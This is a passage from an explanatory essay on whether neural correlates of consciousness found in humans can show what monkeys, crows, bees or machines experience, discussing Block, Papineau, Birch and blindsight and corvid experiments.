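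People came to trust thermometers over touch in much the same way, but only after touch had given contradictory results. There is some reason to doubt the reports in the inattention experiment, because participants gave them afterwards, from memory. They may have seen the squares, but their reliance on memory is not evidence that they did. If recurrent processing can occur without experience, researchers who adopted Lamme's definition would attribute experiences to people and animals that never had them, and could not use reports to correct the mistake.

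## Why does a correlate found in humans not settle what other creatures experience?

Suppose neuroscientists resolved their disputes over the correlate of visual experience in humans, then found the same activity in a crow but not in a bee. It would not follow that the crow has visual experiences or that the bee has none.

### The missing premises

Let F stand for the neural feature that researchers have found. The argument about the crow has three steps:

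1. Whenever F occurs in a healthy adult human, that person has an experience.
2. F occurs in the crow.
3. Therefore the crow has an experience.

Experiments in which people report their experiences can support the claim that a neural feature F is a correlate of consciousness in humans, and recordings from crows can support the claim that crows have F. But to conclude that crows have experiences, we must also assume that F is enough for experience in a crow's brain as well as in a human one. Chalmers defines a correlate as sufficient only under certain conditions, and in the human experiments those conditions have always included the rest of a working human brain. The evidence therefore shows that F is enough in combination with the rest of a human brain. A crow has F in a different kind of brain, and nobody has tested that combination in a creature that can describe its experiences.

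The bee's lack of F would rule out experience only if F were necessary for it. Chalmers's definition does not require that, even in humans. If researchers did discover that people never have the experience without F, they would know only that a human brain needs F to produce it. A brain organized differently might produce experience in another way.

Someone who had studied only petrol engines could make both mistakes. Knowing that a spark ignites the fuel, they might infer that a diesel engine cannot run because it has no spark plugs. They might also expect a gas lighter to turn a wheel because it makes a spark.

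Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, point out that human experiments also don't make the comparison needed for a bee. The person in a masking experiment is conscious throughout, whereas the question about a bee is whether it is conscious at all. Browning and Veit call a process in a being without any experience "nonconscious", to distinguish it from an unconscious process in a conscious being.

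People can learn to blink at a signal that comes shortly before a puff of air to the eye, with a gap between the two. They do not learn this if researchers hide the signal from conscious perception, so in humans this kind of learning seems to require conscious processing. But a creature with no conscious processing might have evolved another way to link the signal to the puff across the gap. To find out whether the learning is a valid sign of consciousness, researchers would have to check that nonconscious creatures lack it, and they cannot identify those creatures without already having a valid sign.

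### One signal, five descriptions

Even a researcher who assumes that F has the same effect in every brain must decide what F is. Suppose the correlate in humans is the late activity across frontal and parietal cortex that workspace theorists have linked to conscious perception. The table describes this activity in five ways, from the most specific to the most general, and shows which creatures fit each description. The robot in the table is a simple floor cleaner. Its bump sensor writes to a shared memory, and separate programs for steering, mapping and sounding an alarm all read from it.

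| Description of the activity | Macaque | Crow | Honeybee | Simple robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity in the human prefrontal cortex | No | No | No | No |
| Activity in layered cortex of the mammalian kind | Yes | No | No | No |
| Long-range feedback between brain areas | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, across a tiny brain | Only if an engineer adds it |
| Broadcast to many systems | Yes | Probably | Perhaps | Yes, if three count as many |
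| Information available for action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are approximate. A macaque's prefrontal cortex is homologous to a human's, so a macaque fails the first description only if it is read very literally. Whether a bee broadcasts information depends on what counts as a separate system. Still, more general descriptions fit more creatures, and a general enough description also fits a household appliance.

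When a person sees a word on a screen, all five descriptions are true at once. Human evidence can weaken the most specific and the most general of them. Patients who perceive normally after extensive prefrontal damage count against the most specific. As Papineau notes in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, people are often unaware of the visual processing that guides their hands. Information can therefore be available for some actions without being conscious, which weakens the most general description. A defender might require the information to be available for many kinds of action, but that is close to saying it must be broadcast.

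The three descriptions in the middle are much harder to separate. In a human, the broadcast travels through layered cortex along long-range connections that run in both directions. An experimenter cannot get a healthy person's brain to broadcast a word without using the cortex. More experiments of the same kind would therefore fit all three descriptions equally well, but the descriptions imply different things about crows.

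In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001), Block describes a similar division among theorists. Functionalists identify consciousness with a role, such as making information globally accessible. Physicalists, in his sense, identify it with whatever biological process performs that role in humans. A functionalist will therefore be most interested in the last two descriptions in the table, and a physicalist in the ones above them.

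### Asking a silicon double

Papineau argues that a more varied sample would not help settle the matter, even in an ideal case. To get such a sample, researchers would look for a creature that fits some of the descriptions but not others, and then find out whether it has experiences.

Papineau imagines a silicon double of a human, organised in the same way in detail. When a pin pricks a human, a physical state occurs, which he calls P. That state has a structure, S, which the double shares. The double therefore feels pain if pain is S, but not if pain is P. Asking the double would not settle the question, because its organisation guarantees that it will say "I am in pain" in either case. To know what its words mean, researchers would first need to know whether pain is S or P.

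Researchers can test vervet monkeys and record from their brains, but the monkeys cannot say what they experience. Papineau writes that, for all such research establishes, the monkeys might have experiences very like ours or none at all.

Papineau argues that we can still trust other people's reports because other people are physically like us in the relevant ways, which gives us an independent reason to think they have similar experiences. He then imagines discovering that pain involves different neurons but the same computations in men and women. Women could still trust one another's reports of pain, but could no longer assume that men's reports referred to the same feeling. Reports are therefore good evidence only among creatures that are alike in whatever respect matters, and nobody knows which respect that is.

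As Chin explains in *Artificial Consciousness*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz reached a similar conclusion in 2003, although he had a detailed theory of human consciousness. On his theory, we consciously perceive something when attention makes a view of it, from a particular vantage point, available to working memory. He described this process in psychological and computational terms, and as a circuit linking temporal, parietal and frontal cortex. He then asked which of these levels matters for experience.

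The natural test is to change one level while holding the others constant, and see whether experience changes. To test the biological level, a surgeon would replace a person's neurons with silicon chips that did the same computing. But the chips would also preserve the person's behaviour, including everything they said about sunsets and pain, so observers could not tell whether the person's experience had survived. Prinz concluded that even a successful theory of human consciousness would leave us "agnostic about artificial experience".

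Other philosophers use the same thought experiment to argue that the material does not matter. Godfrey-Smith (2023) traces the idea to Zenon Pylyshyn and Chalmers, and acknowledges its "great intuitive force". If a surgeon replaced your neurons one by one and you kept talking as usual, it would be strange if your experience had been fading. But finding an outcome strange does not give us evidence against it. The argument would also apply only to a being that matched a human in fine detail, and no bee or octopus comes close.

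### Block's harder problem

What philosophers call the hard problem of consciousness is to explain why a brain state goes with one experience rather than another, or with any experience at all. Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, adds a problem about how we could know which other beings are conscious. His example is Commander Data, an android in the television series *Star Trek*. Block stipulates that Data's mental states have all the causes and effects that common sense associates with ours. Damage makes him moan, for instance. But the mechanisms inside him have nothing relevant in common with human brains. Block's argument has four main steps:

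1. We have no reason to think that such a being is impossible.
2. Data's similarity to us in function is a reason to think he is conscious, but further discoveries could cancel it.
3. The difference in his physical make-up is not enough to justify believing that he has no experience.
4. We therefore have no adequate ground for either belief, and do not even know what such a ground would be like.

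To illustrate the second step, Block imagines a being whose equivalent of pain is the neural state that regulates the pituitary gland in us. That state involves no experience in humans, so discovering this would weaken the case that the being feels pain, even if it moaned as though it did.

Block argues that the difficulty arises because a science of consciousness must start from humans. A theory that also covered Data would need him among its examples, but researchers could not include him without already knowing whether he was conscious. Block allows that the question may one day become testable. He adds that the octopus is a more complicated case of the same problem, because it differs from us functionally as well as physically.

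One objection is that similar effects have similar causes, so if experience helps to produce our behaviour, it should also help to produce the same behaviour in Data. Block answers with two computers that carry out the same computations, one using electricity and the other using fluid in pipes. Fluid drives the hydraulic computer, but we would be wrong to infer that the electronic one contains fluid.

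The philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that Block misunderstands why similar function counts as evidence of consciousness. McLaughlin thinks it counts because it usually indicates a similar physical make-up. We think babies are conscious, although they function very differently from adults, because we know they are physically like us. The same applies, less strongly, to rabbits. A robot that behaved exactly like a baby would not persuade us in the same way. McLaughlin argues that once we know what Data is made of, we should conclude that he is not conscious.

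McLaughlin seems right about how people judge babies and rabbits. Block replies that this doesn't show which shared properties matter. Data still shares our organisation at the level of common sense, and McLaughlin has not shown that consciousness is something other than that organisation. Block also holds that our inability to find out whether Data is conscious is no evidence that he isn't. His reply matters for octopuses because McLaughlin's reasoning would count against their being conscious simply because they are built differently from us.

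### How much of a workspace is enough?

Theories that describe consciousness in terms of what the mind does face a similar difficulty with real animals. Shevlin (2021), in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, argues that other animals and machines are unlikely to have exactly the human architecture, so anyone applying a theory to them must say how closely they have to match that architecture. Shevlin calls this the specificity problem. For global workspace theory, SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022) asks whether a workspace must be connected to particular human abilities, such as planning, self-awareness or memory for past events.

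In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) asks how much of a healthy adult's workspace is needed for experience. Would the network still be enough without the system for speech, or without the system for understanding other people's minds as well? If the full human set of systems is required, no other animal is conscious, though we have no reason to think that experience depends on language or social norms. If any broadcast is enough, very simple robots are conscious. Birch sees no principled way to choose a point in between. Researchers would first need to know which animals and which brain-damaged people are conscious, which is what they wanted to use the theory to find out.

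Birch calls the resulting choice a "dilemma of demandingness". The evidence that a complete human workspace is enough for experience is fairly strong because it comes from people who can report what they experience, but that condition is too strict to be useful for studying animals. Merker's midbrain theory sets a much easier condition that a wide range of animals could meet, but the evidence for it is weak because it comes from children with hydranencephaly and others who cannot say what they feel.

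A theorist might propose that consciousness comes in degrees, so that an animal is more conscious the more its workspace resembles ours. But that makes the human workspace the standard for every other mind, and it is not obvious that having some experience rather than none can be a matter of degree. A more cautious option is to treat a partial match as partial evidence of consciousness, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the missing parts matter to consciousness.

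### How far does shared ancestry reach?

The most practical reply is that shared evolutionary history reduces the differences between species. Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, write that findings are easier to extend between species with homologous brain structures, as in many mammals. Extending them to distantly related animals is much harder, and extending them to machines is harder still.

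Shared ancestry helps because it supplies some of the missing background. Along with a feature that resembles F, a macaque has inherited a thalamus, a layered cortex and a brainstem from the ancestors it shares with us, and these are connected much as ours are. The combination of F and B that researchers tested in humans is therefore largely present in the macaque. The animal might still lack experience because of some small difference, but a sceptic would have to suggest one and explain why it matters.

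The argument from shared ancestry weakens gradually as species become more distantly related. Humans and crows last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and the mammalian cortex evolved after their lineages split. Much of the deeper brain is still homologous, so a researcher who thinks experience depends on the midbrain can apply the human findings to crows almost as easily as to macaques, but one who thinks it depends on layered cortex cannot. How strongly shared ancestry supports the inference therefore depends on which level of description is right.

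For bees, shared ancestry provides very little evidence about what they experience. Their lineage split from ours more than 500 million years ago, and most of the complex structures in the two brains probably evolved independently. Birch contrasts bees with bats. Bats find their way by echolocation, a sense most of us cannot imagine having, but they are mammals, and we readily accept that they have experiences. Bees use sight and smell, as we do, but they have about a million neurons to our roughly 100 billion, organised very differently. Bees and octopuses can see, navigate and learn without a cortex or thalamus, which raises the question of which of their similarities to us matter (article quoted in New Savanna, 2025).

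Ancestry is also better evidence for experience than against it. If humans and another animal inherited a structure from a common ancestor, it may well have the same function in both. But an animal that lacks the structure may have evolved a different one with the same function, just as birds and insects evolved wings separately.

### Choosing the best explanation

Scientists often accept a hypothesis that their data don't strictly prove, because it explains things better than its rivals. Block's example is the claim that water is H2O. Water molecules lock into an open lattice when they freeze, and the lattice is less dense than the liquid, so ice floats. If water were only correlated with H2O, we could explain only why something correlated with ice floats on something correlated with water. Perhaps researchers could identify experience with one of the descriptions in the table for a similar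 reason.

Chin thinks we cannot use simplicity to decide whether consciousness is the human neural circuit or the more abstract organisation it implements, because both accounts need both structures. If researchers choose the circuit, they still need the abstract organisation to explain why a silicon duplicate behaves as we do, and if they choose the organisation, they still need the circuit to explain how humans implement it.

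Block adds a reason to doubt that two different mechanisms could be grouped together. When molten glass cools, it hardens without forming a lattice. Scientists could define freezing to include both forming a lattice and hardening like glass, but they prefer to recognise two processes. If bees turned out to use a different mechanism to do what we do, the same preference would favour treating the two mechanisms separately. It would give no reason to think that both produce experience or that only ours does.

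Real animals provide a little more evidence than the imaginary duplicates, whose similarities to us are stipulated. If a monkey makes the same odd mistakes as humans in a visual illusion, a shared mechanism is a better explanation than coincidence, especially as anatomists can find the matching structures. If a bee makes those mistakes, the best explanation may be that its brain has evolved a similar solution to the same visual problem. This supports a similarity of function, but it doesn't answer the original question of whether functional similarity brings experience with it.

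### Is there always an answer?

Papineau, who thinks that experiences are material states, proposes that in some cases there is nothing further to find out. We formed our concept of pain by using it to pick out human pains, and in humans P and S always occur together, so nothing in how we use the concept determines which of them it refers to. On his view, there is therefore no fact about whether the silicon double, which has S without P, is in pain.

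Papineau borrows an analogy from Block about a community with a traditional word for whale oil. Traders bring a petroleum product that looks the same and burns as well. The old word applies to the new product if it meant anything with that look and use, but not if it meant a substance from whales. The speakers had never needed to choose between these meanings, so their past usage may not settle which is right. Someone who knew everything about both liquids and still asked whether the new one was *really* whale oil would be making a mistake. Papineau thinks we make the same mistake about the double because we can't help imagining pain as something beyond its material properties.

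Most people will object that the double must feel something or nothing. Papineau agrees that its state is definite in itself, "however that is", but thinks our concept is too vague to settle whether the state is similar enough to ours to count. This is easier to accept for pain than for experience in general, because an unfamiliar sensation might be neither clearly pain nor clearly something else, yet still be a sensation. Papineau extends the argument to consciousness itself, and doubts that the phrase "like something to be" sharply separates conscious from non-conscious things among cats, fish, slugs, plants and stones. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) identifies several problems in his case for vagueness and concludes that it fails.

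His view is most relevant to animals that fit some descriptions of the human correlate but not others, such as bees and perhaps crows. According to Times Higher Education's *No way into Moggy's mind*, a review of his 2002 book, he also applies it to cats and holds that even an omniscient God could not decide their case. That seems too strong. A cat has layered cortex, long-range feedback and information that many systems can use, so most of the candidates that survive the human evidence give the same answer for cats. The answer becomes unclear only if the candidates include something more demanding, such as the ability to think about one's own mental states.

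The philosopher Peter Carruthers reaches a related conclusion from global workspace theory. In The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), he argues that any line between animals whose workspaces are similar enough to ours and those whose workspaces are not would be "a stipulation, not a discovery". He does not think this matters, since on his view consciousness adds no extra property to the world. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, replies that the argument extends easily to other cognitive theories and proves too much. The argument is also hard to confine to animals, because the workspaces of babies and people with brain injuries differ from those of healthy adults too. It would imply that a baby is conscious only by stipulation, which few parents would accept.

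Birch argues in another paper that on this kind of materialism, the moral status of many non-mammalian animals is indeterminate, because the candidate properties occur together in fully conscious humans but are distributed very differently among animals. Someone deciding how to kill a lobster could not then learn whether it suffers, even from a complete science of lobsters.

Chin suggests making the concept more precise, as biologists have done with "species". Some biologists define a species by interbreeding, others by common descent or ecological role, and at least nine definitions remain serious candidates. Biologists choose the one that suits their research and say which they mean. Researchers could similarly distinguish states that share our neural mechanism from states that share only its abstract organisation. This would prevent some confusion, but Chin recognises that it leaves open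 what each kind of state is like for the creature and whether it matters morally. Most people who knew which kind of state a lobster had would still want to know whether it was in pain, whereas a biologist who knows which populations interbreed and how they are related may have nothing left to ask about whether they are one species.

### How the choice decides the case of insects

Overgaard contrasts two views of how mental states relate to the brain to show how much depends on the level of description. On the view he calls structure-function identity, a mental state depends on a specific neural structure, so perceiving a face is activity in the fusiform gyrus. On the other view, multiple realisation, other structures could perform the same function. Insects are unlikely to be conscious if consciousness is tied to structures found in humans, but they may well be if it is tied to a function.

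Whether global workspace theory allows insects to be conscious depends on the version. The original version is about cognitive systems rather than brain areas. Overgaard notes evidence that insects have attention and that bees and flies have working memory, so insects could be conscious under this version. Later, neural versions require prefrontal networks, which insects do not have, so these versions rule out insect consciousness. The experiments on human perception that support the theory do not show which version applies to insects.

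Overgaard favours a model on which information is conscious to the extent that it is available for action. The model grew out of research on how people recover abilities after brain injury, as the brain reorganises to do the same job with different tissue. He concludes that insects are very likely conscious if the model is right. But recovery in patients shows only that one set of human neurons can sometimes replace another, so applying the model to a bee's nervous system requires a large further inference.

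He also argues that tying consciousness to human brain regions has an awkward consequence. Experiments suggest that insects make decisions, have emotion-like states and perhaps monitor their own certainty. On the structural view, all of this would happen in "total darkness", although there is little evidence that such processes can all occur unconsciously in humans. This counts somewhat against the structural view, but the evidence is again about what happens unconsciously in beings who are conscious, so Browning and Veit's distinction applies. Even if humans do something only consciously, other creatures that do it may not be conscious.

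The contrast also leaves out intermediate positions. Someone who accepts multiple realisation can still deny that bees are conscious, if consciousness requires a more elaborate function than any a bee's brain performs. Identifying experience with a neural process also doesn't require identifying it with a place in the human brain. If the process is recurrent signalling between sensory areas, as Lamme proposes, a bee could have it without a cortex.

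## What has been found in monkeys and crows?

Monkeys have a primary visual cortex homologous to ours, so researchers can check whether damage to it affects them as it affects us. People with this damage sometimes have blindsight, which means they can point to a light that they say they cannot see. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig asked whether macaques with the same damage have blindsight too. It is fairly easy to test whether a monkey can locate a light. But *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* points out that monkeys cannot explicitly deny seeing something they respond to, so researchers need a substitute for "I see nothing", which is harder to find.

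Cowey and Stoerig used two tasks. In the forced-choice task, a light appeared on every trial and the monkey had to choose its location. In the yes-no task, some trials had no light, and the monkey was rewarded on those for pressing a large outlined square that stayed on the screen. The monkeys could locate lights in the affected part of their visual field, but in the yes-no task they usually responded to them as if nothing had appeared. Yoshida and Isa (2015) report in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* that people with blindsight later showed a similar discrepancy on the same task.

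Yoshida and Isa also list several flaws in the 1995 experiment. The displays differed between the two tasks, and the monkeys did the tasks months apart. The experiment also lacked a comparison with very faint lights seen with normal vision, which can produce a similar split. Yoshida and Isa therefore removed the left primary visual cortex from two macaques and gave them both tasks in the same session with identical targets. The monkeys responded by looking at the target or, in the yes-no task, by keeping their eyes still if there was none.

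There were two possible positions, so a monkey that saw the target on 80 per cent of trials and guessed on the rest would be right 90 per cent of the time. Yoshida and Isa used this reasoning to calculate how often each monkey should have detected the target in the yes-no task:

| Target | Monkey | Correct in forced choice | Expected detection in yes-no | Actual detection in yes-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
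| In the affected field | T | 94% | 88% | 51% |
| In the affected field | A | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| Faint, in the normal field | T | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| Faint, in the normal field | A | 91% | 82% | 84% |

The monkeys detected far fewer targets than expected in the affected visual field, but about as many as expected when their vision was normal and the target was faint. The shortfall therefore came from the damage to the cortex and not simply from the difficulty of the task.

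### Why a sceptic can still doubt the monkey's "no"

These results closely match human blindsight, but they don't show that monkeys have visual experience unless the yes-no response is a report of it. Crump and Birch explain why a critic such as the psychologist Cecilia Heyes would not accept that it is. Unconscious information might guide the monkey's behaviour in both tasks, with the yes-no task depending more heavily on the damaged cortex. The monkey would then show the same difference between the two tasks without ever experiencing anything.

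Yoshida and Isa acknowledge that a person's yes-no response is an introspective report, whereas a monkey's is "an economical decision to obtain reward". The two kinds of response can also differ within one person. A patient known as G.Y. tended to say "no" when asked whether he had seen something, but this bias disappeared when experimenters told him to guess if he was unsure. Researchers can ask G.Y. for either a report or a guess, but a monkey working for juice has no reason to distinguish them.

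*Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* describes behaviour that depends less on a trained answer. Monkeys with damage on one side searched a screen with their eyes for a hidden area, and a visual cue signalled when they had found it. They learned from the cue even when it appeared in the affected field, but they kept searching afterwards, whereas they stopped when it appeared in the intact field. The researchers suggest that the monkeys were less confident in those cases that they had found the area. One would expect this if they could use the cue without seeing it, though a weak unconscious signal might also leave a monkey uncertain.

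Heyes objects only to the evidence that monkeys have experience. She assumes "on non-scientific grounds" that many animals do. Crump and Birch, who are inclined to think that all mammals and birds are conscious, suggest that the blindsight experiments are better used to study which part of the brain monkeys' visual experiences depend on, assuming monkeys have them. On that assumption, the experiments are good evidence that it is the same part of the cortex as in humans.

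### Two crows and a faint square

Crows are a harder case because they have no layered cortex of the mammalian kind. Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, looked for a correlate of visual experience in two carrion crows by adapting methods used with monkeys. Wagener and Nieder, in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, later analysed the same recordings again and describe each trial in detail:

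1. The crow faced a black screen and kept its head still.
2. On half the trials, a grey square appeared for 0.3 seconds. On the other half, the screen stayed black.
3. The screen was then black for 2.5 seconds.
4. A red or blue square appeared and told the crow how to respond.

The correct response depended on both the grey square and the colour of the cue:

| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
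| There was a grey square | Move the head | Keep still |
| There was no grey square | Keep still | Move the head |

The grey square varied in brightness. The crows almost always detected the brightest squares, but reported the faintest as present only about half the time. The researchers could then compare brain activity between trials with the same display but different responses, as in human experiments with faint stimuli.

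Because the cue came late, a crow waiting for it did not know whether "yes" would require moving its head or keeping still. So if a neuron's activity during the wait differed between "yes" and "no" trials, the difference could not come from preparing either response. If the crows had always moved their heads to signal "yes", neurons that fired before a "yes" might have been preparing the movement.

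The researchers recorded from 480 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a part of the bird forebrain that functions similarly to the mammalian prefrontal cortex. One population responded to the brightness of the square, firing at the same rate for equally faint squares whether the crow later answered "yes" or "no". The firing of a second population varied with the answer, even when the squares were identical, and tended to show the "yes" pattern when a crow wrongly answered "yes" after a blank screen.

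Neurons whose firing varied with the crow's answer were more common after the square had disappeared. Wagener and Nieder first identified neurons that fired differently for a bright square and a blank screen. While the square was visible, 21 of 155 such neurons also fired differently depending on the crow's answer to faint squares. During the wait after it disappeared, 47 of 165 did. Of those 47, 19 fired more before a "yes" and 28 fired more before a "no".

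The firing of individual neurons predicted the answer only modestly. Given one "yes" trial and one "no" trial with faint squares, the firing of an average neuron among these 47 would identify which was which about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On blank trials, the figure was about 55 per cent. The 65 per cent figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose these neurons for their ability to distinguish the two answers. The blank trials are a fairer test, and the result was still reliably above chance.

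Nieder and colleagues called the activity "an empirical marker of avian consciousness". They concluded that sensory consciousness is not confined to animals with a layered cortex.

### A decision or an experience?

Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, accepts that the experiment isolated something between sensing and moving. He thinks it was a perceptual decision, meaning that the crow settled on "square" or "no square" from uncertain evidence. A crow could make that decision with or without experiencing the square, and the recordings would be the same. He also notes that researchers have found similar activity in other species without calling it a correlate of consciousness. Crump and Birch mention one such case from 2001, in which activity in macaques' primary visual cortex predicted the animals' responses to easily visible stimuli. The researchers described it more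 cautiously, as a representation that might lie between sensing and deciding.

Gutfreund's third objection is that if neural activity representing a choice were enough to show consciousness, every animal that chooses would count as conscious. All active animals make choices that depend partly on noisy evidence and partly on their internal state, and something in the nervous system must represent each choice. Nieder and colleagues could reply that their crows followed a flexible rule, which not all animals can learn. But then the evidence for consciousness would be the learning rather than the neural activity.

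The timing gives some support to Gutfreund's reading. In the neurons that fired more for "no", information about the crow's answer rose shortly after the square appeared, faded during the first half of the wait, and rose again towards the end. In the "yes" neurons, this information also increased just before the cue. An experience of a square shown for 0.3 seconds would not obviously grow stronger two seconds later, but a crow about to use its answer might well recall it. In human experiments, researchers usually treat this sort of memory as a consequence of seeing. The crow might remember the square consciously, but the recordings cannot show that it does.

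Crump and Birch raise a different objection. If researchers flash a stop signal and then mask it, people may hold back a movement without consciously seeing the signal, and a crow that keeps still after a faint square might be doing something similar. Unconscious responses of this kind usually come from a small set of prepared options, and the crows' training gave them plenty of time to prepare. Nieder told Crump and Birch that one crow had 26,000 training trials and the other 41,000.

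The crows' task is not very similar to responding to masked signals, because the crows had to keep information for 2.5 seconds and then combine it with a rule. People seem to need conscious perception to keep information over such a delay, so the crows' behaviour is better evidence of consciousness than a simple stop response. But other animals may manage it without consciousness, as Browning and Veit warned.

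Crump and Birch would find a flexible response more convincing. A person who has learned to press a button for "seen" can switch to tapping a foot when asked, but the crows answered only in the way they had learned over thousands of trials. A better test might require them to combine several features of an object, such as its colour and shape, or to report with one sense something they had learned about with another. If they succeeded, the evidence for experience would be their behaviour. Recording their neurons would help to locate the basis of the experience but would hardly strengthen the case that the experience existed. Crump and Birch conclude that there is no "neural shortcut" to evidence of conscious perception in animals.

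Avoiding trained reports would not solve the problem either, because the gaze method Hesse and Tsao used with monkeys still relied on human reports.

### What follows if the crows did see the square

In *The conscious crow*, Güntürkün (2021) reads the evidence more favourably. When neurons in humans and other primates follow the subject's report instead of the stimulus, researchers count them as correlates of visual consciousness, and he thinks they should apply the same standard to crows. This is a good argument against anyone who accepts the evidence from monkeys but rejects similar evidence from birds without giving a reason. It doesn't work against Heyes or Gutfreund, who doubt that such evidence is enough in monkeys either.

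Nieder (2021), in *Consciousness without cortex*, explains that the crow's nidopallium and the mammalian cortex develop from different parts of the embryonic forebrain and contain different types of neuron. Researchers have found cortex-like layers and columns in birds' sensory areas, but these do not extend to the area where Nieder and colleagues recorded. If the crows did experience the square, they would therefore be a case of multiple realisation in a real animal, at least for the kind of activity the experiment measured. Even then, the result would not prove that the experience arose in the area they recorded from, since the neurons there might have been using information about an experience produced in the visual areas or the midbrain.

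Nieder and Güntürkün both see a resemblance between the crow results and global workspace theory. The crows' brain activity first reflected the stimulus and later their answer. In a monkey experiment that Nieder describes, both seen and unseen stimuli activated visual areas, but only seen ones produced sudden, strong and lasting activity in the prefrontal cortex. The crow's nidopallium caudolaterale is a major hub with connections to many specialised areas, so it is well placed to broadcast information. Nobody has yet shown that it does, because the researchers recorded only from this area. Nieder suggests testing this by recording from several areas at once.

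Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, think that any of three major theories could explain the crow data:

| Theory | How it could explain the activity | What researchers still need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | The activity is part of a broadcast that makes the square conscious | Compare seen and unseen squares across the whole network |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback in the visual areas produces the experience, and the recorded area makes it available for memory and report | Switch the feedback on and off |
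| Integrated information theory | The activity only serves the task, and experience depends on the brain's causal structure | Estimate how integrated the bird's brain is when it is awake, asleep and under anaesthesia |

The three theories disagree about where experience arises and what produces it, so data that fit all of them do not favour any. The neurons that fired more for "no" may be slightly difficult for workspace theorists to explain, because they usually describe ignition as a response to a stimulus, not to its absence. Maldarelli and Güntürkün point out, however, that training had made the absence of a square important to the crows. The "no" neurons also fit Gutfreund's reading well, because any animal that has to act on "no square" must somehow represent that answer, whether or not it experiences the absence.

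Researchers have not yet given birds some of the standard tests used in humans, including binocular rivalry and flash suppression. Birds do seem to perceive ambiguous displays in more than one way. In one experiment, pigeons viewed flashing lights that could appear to move either horizontally or vertically, and their responses alternated between the two. Recording neurons during such alternations would let researchers compare two percepts of equal strength, which is an advantage over comparing seeing a faint square with seeing nothing.

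Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, assume from the start that crows and their relatives have experiences, and ask what those experiences are like. They treat the first stage of activity in the crow experiment as unconscious detection and the second as conscious perception. This is reasonable if one accepts their assumption, and it resembles how researchers use the monkey experiments to locate visual experience in an animal already thought to have it.

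### Looking away from a star

Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and his colleagues tried to find evidence of consciousness in macaques from behaviour alone. In *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys* (2021), they report seven experiments with people and monkeys. They looked for a task in which seeing a cue and failing to see it have opposite effects, rather than one that only a conscious animal could do.

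*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) describes one version, in which a reward was hidden in one of two treasure chests on a screen. A star flashed at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was clearly visible, people quickly learned to choose the opposite chest. When the researchers masked it after 17 or 33 milliseconds, people said they had not seen it, and they did worse than chance because the star drew them towards the wrong chest. Monkeys also learned the rule with visible stars, but with the briefest ones they chose correctly only 43.5 per cent of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials.

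A second version measured how fast four macaques and a group of people looked at a target that appeared opposite the star. The brief stars again lasted 17 or 33 milliseconds, and the long ones 250. Compared with stars that gave no information about the target, long stars made both species faster and brief ones made them slower.

This reversal is more informative than a drop in performance would be. If a brief cue were just a less useful version of a long one, it should help a little or not at all, not make the animal perform worse. Ben-Haim and colleagues conclude that monkeys have two modes of processing, one very like human visual awareness.

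The first conclusion is much safer than the second. Gutfreund explains how two unconscious processes could produce the same reversal. A sudden flash attracts attention by reflex, and an animal can learn to override the reflex if the flash is strong enough to enter working memory. A brief flash might trigger the reflex but be too weak for the learned response, so the animal would look the wrong way. Hampton (2021), in *Animal consciousness: Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?*, adds that people can learn grammar and complex movements unconsciously, and asks why they should need consciousness just to look away from a star. He thinks success cannot show that an animal is conscious until someone can explain what consciousness contributes to the task.

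Ben-Haim and colleagues tried to separate awareness from the strength of the cue. Partway through one experiment, they told some of the human participants about the briefly shown stars. Many then reported seeing them and performed nearly as well as people who were shown the stars for longer, although the stars were no stronger than before. In another experiment, they told people the rule at the start, so they had nothing to learn. People still did better than chance when they saw the star and worse than chance when they did not. These are good controls, but telling people about a star also draws their attention to it, which may strengthen the brain's response. The researchers could not give the monkeys the same instructions or ask them what they saw.

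Gutfreund calls the argument circular. The researchers used human reports to show that the task distinguishes conscious from unconscious perception, and then gave the task to monkeys, which cannot report what they experience. The argument works only if an animal that responds like a human also has similar experiences, which was the original question.

"Circular" is slightly too strong, because the human experiments were a real test. People's reports might not have matched the two patterns of behaviour. But Ben-Haim and colleagues need a further reason to think that the match holds in monkeys. Crump and Birch argue that human and macaque brains are similar, which makes it less likely that the same behaviour comes from awareness in one species and only from signal strength in the other. But this similarity already made it very plausible that macaques are conscious, so the argument is strongest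 for the animals whose consciousness was least in doubt. Even in rats, masking does not reliably produce the human pattern, and the argument from brain similarity can hardly be made for a bee or an octopus.

Gutfreund believes that no experiment could do better. He remains agnostic about consciousness in all other animals and thinks the science will never resolve the question, even as it matures. His examples show that the behaviour and recordings are compatible with an absence of experience, but he goes further and says that a monkey without experience fits the evidence *equally* well. Two explanations can both fit an experiment while one is more probable for other reasons, such as shared ancestry. Gutfreund accepts that resemblance to ourselves is a sensible guide for animal welfare, but denies that it can replace scientific reasoning.

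### Why each study needs the other kind of evidence

Crump and Birch notice that the two experiments have opposite gaps. Nieder and colleagues recorded neurons, but they had to make an untested assumption about behaviour, that a trained head movement is a report of an experience. Ben-Haim and colleagues recorded behaviour, but to rule out signal strength in macaques they had to assume, also without testing it, that macaque brains work much like ours.

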